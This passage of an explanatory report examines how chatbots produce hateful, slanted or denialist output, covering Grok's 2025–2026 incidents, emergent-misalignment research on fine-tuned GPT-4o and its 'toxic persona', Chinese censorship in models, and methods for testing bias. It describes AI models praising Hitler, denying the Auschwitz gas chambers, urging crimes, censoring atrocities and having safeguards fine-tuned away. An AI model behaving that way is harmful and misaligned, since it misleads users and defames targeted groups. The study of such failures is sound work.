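The published line may still have contributed by reinforcing Grok's permission to offend. xAI introduced the two sets of instructions within a few days of each other, so their effects cannot be separated by dates alone. xAI evidently did not think the line had contributed, because Willison found the same line in the prompt of Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July.

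### What critics disputed

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Some users certainly provoked it, but observers also found antisemitic replies in threads where nobody had clearly asked for them. The company's later account helps explain both, since a bot instructed to match the tone of a thread could post such replies without an explicit request. That account also weakens Musk's explanation, because xAI had written much of the compliance into Grok's instructions.

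The second dispute was over whether the model itself was biased. Members of Congress had asked why, if Grok "readily generates Nazi ideology" once certain filters are gone, a reasonable observer should not conclude that the bias lies in its training data and weights. In August 2025, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told them in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

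Both sides may be right. Lim's statement is about what changed on 7 July, and the change in the instructions is enough to explain why the posts began that night. The lawmakers were asking why such a small change could produce them. A model can have weak safeguards even if no one has altered it, and the Gab example showed how much an instruction's effect depends on those safeguards. xAI could have answered the lawmakers' question by running the added lines on other companies' models, but its account includes no such comparison.

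There is some independent evidence that Grok also tended to copy its users' tone outside those 16 hours. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic, and the researchers then read them all. Most were obscene or casually insulting. They tended to go to users who asked Grok to play a character or who were abusive themselves, and Grok mirrored the abusive users' language.

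The low rate is weak evidence about 8 July, because the team took only about 150 conversations from each six-hour period that month and X had deleted many of the worst posts. The classifier flagged no attacks on people's identity, even in a period that included the "MechaHitler" posts. The researchers therefore call their figure a lower bound.

### A bias that nobody wrote down

Within days of the Hitler posts, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the chatbot for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When data scientist Jeremy Howard ran the same test, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers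 find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*.

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide for its answer. The wording of the question mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides. In another user's test, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

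xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for the company's or Musk's. Asked for its surname, it had searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Two days earlier it had written that following Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was coming, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. An output that favours the owner is therefore not proof that someone ordered it, which is worth remembering about the February and May episodes as well.

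### The New York Times comparison

xAI did, however, change Grok's political answers on purpose. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes one case. A user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite themes.

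The New York Times tested how much such edits changed Grok's answers. Its reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface programmers use to access a model directly. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they used the different system prompts that xAI had given Grok over time. Because the questions stayed the same, a consistent difference in answers between prompts suggests that the prompts caused it, provided the underlying model did not change as well.

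According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 questions, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. When asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under its 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. In June, Musk had promised a fix after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

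Immediately after the Hitler posts, an update swung Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed the change within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions. That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that much of the slant on X came from the prompt.

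The comparison can't reproduce the hateful posts of 8 July, because the published prompts did not include the retired lines and questions sent through an API have no hostile thread around them. A conservative answer about taxes is also not hateful. But the comparison does show limits to xAI's control over Grok. xAI wanted Grok to move right, yet about a third of the answers moved left. Instructions to distrust the media or be politically incorrect plainly had effects that xAI did not choose, and xAI was rewriting those instructions every few days on a live service.

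### November 2025: the gas chambers at Auschwitz

On a Monday in November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to that purpose, not to mass executions. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still online that Wednesday evening and had drawn a million views. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

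This is an old form of outright Holocaust denial. Deniers exploit the fact that the camp also used Zyklon B to kill lice in clothing, in separate rooms. In the gas chambers, the SS used it to murder people, most of them Jews. In two of the Birkenau crematoria, mechanical ventilation cleared the gas so that prisoners could remove the bodies.

No instruction behind this post is publicly known, nor is any explanation from xAI. Grok may have drawn on denialist text in its training data or search results, or matched the tone of a thread. The July instructions are an unlikely cause, since xAI said it had deleted them. The post appeared four months after xAI announced measures to block hate speech before Grok posts, and it stayed up for about two days.

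### March 2026: abuse on request

In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments and telling it not to hold back. It responded with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism and mocked football disasters. One post blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which led to the deaths of 97 of them. Police first blamed the fans, but in 2016 an inquest jury found that the victims were unlawfully killed and that the fans' behaviour had not contributed. Grok also wrote abusive posts about the 1971 Ibrox disaster and the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players.

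Here the known instruction came from users. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* quotes "don't hold back" from the request about Ibrox, which came from an account with a rival club's branding. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* reports that when people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok called it a "prompted, exaggerated response" and said it was not hate speech under British law because football fans are not a protected group. That argument is a chatbot's output, not the company's position, and it would not cover the posts about Islam and Hinduism, since the law Grok cited protects religious groups.

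Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026) reports that Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told a committee of MPs on 9 March that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. Grok then left some requests for vulgar comments unanswered, which may mean that xAI had blocked them. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". The communications regulator Ofcom, which can fine X under the Online Safety Act, was aware of them.

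Users played a larger part here than in any earlier episode, because they asked for abuse and Grok produced it. But they only asked for a style and used no technical trick. Asking for a style is one of the two patterns that Migliarini and colleagues had found in the 2025 data.

### Intent in each episode

| Episode | Best-supported reading | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, filter on sources | An employee wanted the output and acted without authority | The only account of who approved it is xAI's |
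| May 2025, "white genocide" | Somebody at xAI wanted Grok to endorse the claim, without authority according to the company | xAI has not named the person or given a motive |
| May 2025, Holocaust death toll | A careless side effect of the same instruction | xAI has not confirmed the link |
| July 2025, praise of Hitler | Nobody wanted it; xAI was careless and may have knowingly taken the risk | What xAI's staff knew beforehand |
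| November 2025, gas chambers | Careless, at least in leaving the post online | The cause is unknown |
| March 2026, abuse on request | Users wanted it, and xAI failed to prevent it | Whether xAI's own instructions encouraged it |

The July incident is the hardest to classify because it involved two separate acts, writing the old lines and later reactivating them. The reactivation looks like an accident, since it only caused xAI trouble and the company published the embarrassing text itself. But someone at xAI had deliberately written that Grok should not be afraid to offend. That person evidently wanted it to offend some people but did not specify whom, so the target depended on the thread Grok was replying in.

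xAI says that it tests the bot before releasing changes, including on the range of characters found on X. Either it did not run those tests on the change of 7 July or the tests missed what X's users found within hours. Staff saw the posts in the morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 in the afternoon, so if xAI was giving Pacific time throughout, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew. A group of senators called the company's failure to take reasonable precautions "reckless" in a letter published by the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2025), *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*.

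Strictly, recklessness requires that someone foresaw the danger. Tay had shown what hostile users can do to a bot that imitates them, and in May Grok had gone from scepticism about the mainstream to doubt about the Holocaust. More direct evidence of foresight may come from a lawsuit that Jimmy Ba's former subordinate at xAI, the engineer Devin Kim, filed in June 2026. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). His complaint says that the Hitler posts proved him right. It blames Ba, a co-founder of xAI, rather than Musk, who it says had ordered proper testing, according to Bellan's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026).

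These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not immediately respond to them. If Kim can show that he gave such warnings before July 2025, xAI's conduct would look less like carelessness and more like accepting a known risk. No inside witness is needed to show that xAI knew of the danger by March 2026, because its own ablations had shown eight months earlier that Grok could turn hateful when it put engaging a user ahead of its other instructions.

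## How fine-tuning builds bias or denial into a model

Gab and xAI steered their chatbots with written instructions, and users managed to read some of them. A developer who fine-tunes a model to deny an atrocity needs no such instructions during the conversation, so there are none for users to find.

### Raising the probability of chosen answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions and writes, buys or generates the answer it wants the model to give to each one. The training program computes the probability the model currently assigns to each wanted answer and converts this into a loss, a number that is large when the answer is improbable. The symbols have the same meanings as for Gab's chatbot, except that t₁, t₂ and so on are now the tokens of the wanted answer.

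loss(w) = −[log P(t₁ | s, q; w) + log P(t₂ | s, q, t₁; w) + log P(t₃ | s, q, t₁, t₂; w) + …]

The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more examples. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so a lower loss means the model has become more likely to write the wanted answer. The loss usually leaves out the tokens of the question and the system prompt, as in the experiments in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). It also doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so if the developer's examples deny the Holocaust, the program will make denial more probable just as efficiently as it would an accurate account.

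Fine-tuning's effect on a single answer is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model gives a denialist answer to a question 1 per cent of the time. The odds are 1 to 99, and the log-odds are about −4.6. If fine-tuning adds 3, the log-odds become −1.6, which is odds of about 1 to 5, or about 17 per cent. Adding another 3 would raise the probability to about 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but fine-tuning can make a rare answer the usual one in this way without teaching the model anything new about the subject.

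All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so training on some questions also changes the answers to others. Developers depend on this because nobody can write an answer to every possible question, but they can't fully control how far the effect spreads.

### Training on ratings

A developer can also train on judgments of the model's own answers. In a common version of the method, the model writes two answers to a question, and a paid rater picks the better one according to the company's manual. A second model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised form of the method, the odds of answer A against answer B change as follows:

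odds after = odds before × e^(score gap ÷ β)

The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty. In the scoring model, the score gap typically represents the log-odds that a rater will prefer A to B. If raters prefer A 19 times out of 20, the gap is about 3, and training with β at 1 shifts the odds about as much as in the example above. Developers often use a smaller β, which makes the shift larger.

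One line in the raters' manual can have the same effect as thousands of written examples. Raters can pass on a bias without sharing or even noticing it, as long as they follow the manual consistently. CBS News describes such manuals as "effectively coding these values into the machine".

xAI's manual for its raters, whom it calls "tutors", became partly public in February 2025, five months before Grok praised Hitler. Business Insider had obtained internal documents and spoken to seven current and former employees. According to its report, which BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reproduces, the company told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI*, a second-hand summary of the same report, adds that the guidelines required "a hard yes" to that question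 and listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias" to avoid unless a user raised them. One worker thought that the staff were training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

None of these instructions directs raters to reward hatred. According to CBS News, the documents also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Applied honestly, the second rule would count against Holocaust denial. Other companies write their values into manuals too. But the documents do show that xAI was deliberately training Grok away from one set of political attitudes, in addition to instructing it. Whether this training caused the Hitler posts is unclear from the documents, because it isn't public which ratings were used for which version of Grok, and xAI's head of legal affairs denied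 that any change in fine-tuning caused the posts.

### Fine-tuning compared with a system prompt

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few hours of writing | A few hundred dollars for a small job; far more for a large staff of raters |
| Persistence | Lasts while the operator keeps sending it | Stays in every copy of the weights |
| Visibility | The chatbot may print it | Nobody can read it off the weights, so proof has to come from datasets, manuals, staff or tests |
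| Reversal | The operator deletes the text | The developer retrains the model or returns to earlier weights, but copies that others have downloaded stay as they are |

Safeguards also come largely from fine-tuning, so they have the same weakness. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that if people can keep training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing much of its alignment. Alignment is the work of making a model act on its developers' intentions and on human values more generally. The maker of an open-weight model can therefore foresee that somebody will remove its safeguards, though not who will do it or why.

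### GPT-4chan and RightWingGPT

An early demonstration came in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the 4chan board whose users had attacked Tay six years before. The data covered more than three years and 3.3 million threads. Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and called it "the most horrible model on the internet", according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). The model reproduced the board's racial slurs and antisemitism.

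He then let bots running the model post on /pol/, where they posed as humans, The Gradient recounts. In one day they wrote about 15,000 posts, which Kilcher said was more than 10 per cent of the board's posts that day. After an upgrade and a second day, the total passed 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, The Next Web reported. Users took several days to realise they were talking to a bot, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people downloaded and copied them before the site cut off access.

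The Stanford academics Percy Liang and Rob Reich led a petition against the release. Its signatories called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and pointed out that people had linked the board to white-supremacist violence, including the shooting in Buffalo a month earlier, in which a gunman murdered ten Black people. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports that Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, also opposed unrestricted deployment but did not sign, because he thought a letter condemning one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

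Kilcher chose the data for its hatefulness, so he plainly wanted hateful output, whatever he personally thought of it. The people he exposed to the bots were mostly used to such language. But he also published the weights, which let anyone use the model elsewhere, and he could not undo that. GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a good score on a general test of truthfulness does not show that a model will avoid hateful output.

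David Rozado, a researcher who studies political bias in chatbots, thought ChatGPT leaned left and wanted to see whether he could make a similar model lean right. In early 2023 he trained a Davinci model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to favour conservative social views, low taxes and small government. He named it RightWingGPT "half-jokingly", he writes in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023). A press report quoted on Slashdot put the training set at about 5,000 examples. The computing cost $300, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that published his work, and the trained model consistently gave right-leaning answers.

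RightWingGPT matters here because it was cheap to make. OpenAI had already spent a great deal on the original training, and Rozado needed only a few thousand examples to redirect the model. It is not a case of hate or denial, and a preference for low taxes is legitimate. Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* reports Rozado's warning that politically aligned AI could polarise society further. Some press coverage treated the project mainly as proof that ChatGPT was biased, but making a second model with the opposite bias could not prove that.

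### Hatred that was not in the training data

Kilcher and Rozado got roughly what they trained for, but fine-tuning can also produce behavior that has almost nothing in common with the training. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples did not mention politics or any group of people. The resulting model wrote flawed code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including praise of Nazis, a wish to enslave humans and a suggestion that a user poison her husband. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

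How often the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers depended on the questions. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 20 per cent on a selected set and 5.9 per cent on a larger one, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight questions in the selected set after seeing which produced interesting behaviour. The lower rate is the better estimate because it came from 48 questions fixed in advance, though even that rate would be disastrous in a public chatbot.

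The software firm AE Studio repeated the experiment, focusing on hatred of groups. Its GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a few examples of insecure code, produced calls for new pogroms against Jews. It expressed hatred of Jews about five times as often as hatred of Black people, according to Al-Sibai in *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*. This figure comes from the company's own account in a newspaper editorial, and it is not a measure of how often either kind of answer appeared. Still, the fine-tuning data contained no antisemitic text, so the antisemitism must have come from what GPT-4o had already learned.

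OpenAI researchers investigated why narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. In an example on OpenAI's website, the original model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting freelance work and selling valuables. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, it recommended robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

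The team then compared the models' internal activity before and after training. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many features, each active in a recognisable kind of text. Of about two million features, ten had the most control over the misalignment. The strongest was active mainly in quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models gave fewer malicious answers. This is good evidence of causation because the researchers changed only that feature.

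Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them vicious. When the model is fine-tuned to give bad advice, becoming more like a vicious character makes that advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The same character's views on money, women and Jews also become more probable. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of a sound model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

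Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is much less uniform than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each on secure and on insecure code so that only the flaw differed. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, none of which invited harm. Only two of the 12, both very large, became clearly more misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In most of the affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach, so they regard the problem as avoidable overtraining.

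Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 training sets in November 2026, and they measured discrimination and abusive content separately from other failures. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The average shift in discrimination ranged from 0.70 for Ministral 3, which has 14 billion weights, to practically zero for Qwen3.8. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect ordinary mistakes. The two newest models barely changed in discrimination or abuse. Qwen3.8 may have changed little because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture, not because it is safer. Model size made no clear difference, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein's finding, but the two teams used different training data and Domingues's team ran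 each combination only once.

In the same study, models trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. A developer who ran only those questions would have passed the models.

Findings vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time when tested on 168 unrelated prompts, with eight answers to each. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also induced misalignment, but minor features of the data greatly affected the outcome, and a seemingly instant recovery depended on the length of the example answers. On present evidence, narrow training can make a model hateful, but nobody can reliably predict whether it will do so in a given model.

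Before February 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on sloppy code had no good reason to expect it to praise Nazis. The danger has since become public knowledge in the field, so a developer can no longer assume that a model is free of bias because its training data contains nothing hateful. A search for slurs in those 6,000 coding examples would have found nothing. A sensible precaution is to ask the finished model many questions about subjects it was not trained on, including ethnic and religious groups.

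OpenAI's team took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of good code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. The team also found that the "toxic persona" became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the ordinary test detected anything. Detecting misalignment this way requires access to the model's internals, which an operator renting somebody else's model does not have.

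The same research can help a developer's defence. Antisemitic output from a fine-tuned chatbot is weak evidence that anyone trained it on antisemitism, and the developer's fault may be that it failed to test the model. The experiments mostly trained models on flawed code and bad advice, so they are not evidence that xAI's rating manual had similar side effects.

### Denial that a state requires

Chinese law pushes developers towards certain omissions. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how this works in practice. Companies whose services can influence public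 opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. They must prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models, so the rules apply directly to fine-tuning. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks compliance. Companies filed 238 services with it in 2024.

The Measures do not list forbidden events, but the state has long censored discussion of two mass crimes. On the night of 3 June 1989 and the following day, Chinese troops clearing the way to Tiananmen Square fired on protesters and bystanders in Beijing, killing at least several hundred people and possibly thousands. From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that these detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

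A chatbot can keep such facts from a user in several ways, which differ morally. If it refuses to answer, the user at least learns that something is missing. If it omits the facts, its answer looks complete but is not. It can also replace the facts with something untrue. Only a false statement can amount to atrocity denial in the strict sense, though an omission can amount to distortion.

Pan and Xu found answers that left out facts, stated falsehoods or disputed the question. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, a model described him as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Liu was a Chinese writer who took part in the 1989 protests, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in state custody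 in 2017. Another answer disputed a question about Wei Jingsheng, who spent about 18 years in prison for his democracy activism, on the grounds that no official information identified him as a democracy activist.

To measure how common this is, they put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. The results below are for questions asked in Chinese.

| Model | Refused to answer |
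|---|---|
| Baichuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

The models rank differently on completely inaccurate answers. DeepSeek gave them about 22 per cent of the time, Baichuan about 8 per cent, and the American models between 6 and 10 per cent. Baichuan also refused most often, so a low error rate may partly reflect how seldom a model answers. Some falsehoods about Chinese dissidents are ordinary errors, since the American models make them too, but DeepSeek's rate is more than double the highest American rate and is harder to explain that way.

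**Whether the rules are the cause.** Models trained on Chinese text could have absorbed the state's omissions without anyone adding them, because censors had already removed so much from the Chinese internet. National slants are also not unique to Chinese models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions of 3,991 political figures by 19 models. It found that how favorably the models described them varied with the region where the model was made, and also varied among American models.

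Pan and Xu give three pieces of evidence that training text alone does not explain the Chinese models' refusals. The models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics. Switching from Chinese to English reduced refusals, but by less than the gap between Chinese and American models. And ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the others. The third piece of evidence is the weakest because ChatGLM also came from a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the regulations caused the censorship.

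A later experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gets closer to a cause by changing one thing at a time. The researchers sent a model the same political request set in China, a foreign country or an invented one. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests that expressed opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and pro-government. This pattern would be odd for a general safety filter, but it matches earlier findings about Chinese censors, who tolerate some criticism and suppress collective action. The experiment does not show at which stage of development the models acquired the pattern.

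**American government tests.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are lower than that multiple may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. The agency also has an interest in the results, which the commerce secretary announced as proof that "American AI dominates".

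Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, however, found that English, French and Japanese questions produced almost the same refusals and official lines as Mandarin ones. Both results may be right, since they concern different products. The second investigation also describes chatbots going beyond silence to denial, dismissing documented facts as "baseless speculation".

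A current censorship score for DeepSeek is hard to find in the same series. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers the model's abilities and costs but gives no such score.

Newer tests suggest that the problem varies across models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 well-founded claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests and that China has subjected Uyghurs to mass detention. In ten of the 19 models tested, compliance on these claims was less than 10 percentage points below that on other political topics. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied more often on the claims about China than on harmless ones. For two Chinese laboratories, some of the models' apparent caution was political censorship. The figures combine all 50 claims, so they do not isolate Tiananmen or Xinjiang.

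The form of the censorship may be changing too. Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese, models moved from refusing outright towards deflecting the question, and *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar move in models that interpret images. A falling refusal rate is not necessarily progress, because a user who gets a smooth answer about stability in Beijing in 1989 is worse informed than one who gets a refusal.

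### Filters, weights and what travels

Some Chinese censorship comes from filters that companies run on questions and answers, rather than from the model itself. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) came across these filters by accident while asking about company reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 times, mainly where a report mentioned Chinese leaders. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quoted Xi Jinping. But one Chinese model answered every such question when the researchers reached it through a different service, so they recommend attributing a refusal to the combination of model and service.

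Censorship fine-tuned into a model is copied along with its weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the pattern in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to distilled models, which are trained on R1's output. A company in Europe or America that builds on such a model can end up withholding the history of Tiananmen from its customers without having decided to.

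This also weakens the excuse that the law requires these omissions. The Measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Their text does not require a company to build the same omissions into weights it releases abroad, although a Chinese company may have other reasons to fear the authorities if it publishes a franker version there.

Ignorance is also a poor excuse if the model has learned the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models to study how to extract information that a model has learned but withholds, such as the detention of protesters after June 1989. If a model answers correctly when a question is worded one way and falsely when it is worded another, the falsehood is not due to a gap in the training text.

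### Retraining DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. Perplexity argued that it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship, eWeek reports. It identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and gathered around 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, according to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. It then fine-tuned the model on factual answers, using the method described at the start of this section to remove bias instead of adding it.

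Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and other models judging whether each answer was evasive or sanitised. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and as good at mathematics and reasoning as before. Perplexity was assessing its own product, on subjects it had chosen to train for.

Others doubt that retraining removes everything. The China Media Project (2025) argues that people who "uncensor" DeepSeek look for deleted facts, whereas the Party has aimed since 1989 to guide public opinion through emphasis and framing as well as removal. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports, based on the agency's own tests, that developers building on Chinese models "struggled to remove embedded information guidance". A model may answer frankly about the 300 topics and still present a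 less famous event in the state's terms.

Even a partial repair gives companies that use such models an alternative. Perplexity took only weeks to make a less censored version of R1, and in February 2025 it published the weights for others to use. A company that now builds on the original R1 and offers it to the public as a source of history can learn from published tests what the model omits, and it can choose the less censored version instead.

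## How tests reveal deliberate bias and trace its cause

A screenshot of a hateful answer shows that a chatbot gave that answer once. Testers need to count such answers across many responses to learn how often the chatbot gives them, and run experiments that change one thing at a time to learn why.

### Choosing the questions

A tester can use three kinds of prompt to find out whether a chatbot denies the Holocaust. A direct question, such as how many Jews Nazi Germany murdered, shows what an ordinary user would get. A leading question contains a false premise, and the tester checks whether the chatbot corrects it. A role-play prompt asks the chatbot to speak as somebody else, which tests its safeguards harder. The denial rate for each kind of prompt should be reported separately, because a denial in reply to a direct question is much stronger evidence against the developer than one that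 a user coaxed out through role-play.

The test also needs comparison questions. A chatbot that agrees with every conspiracy theory has a different fault from one that agrees only with those about Jews. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, therefore included theories unrelated to Jews in its first large study, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025). Researchers had GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama rate their agreement with statements in six categories, 8,600 times per model. Llama, the only open-weight model of the four, did worst on both bias and reliability.

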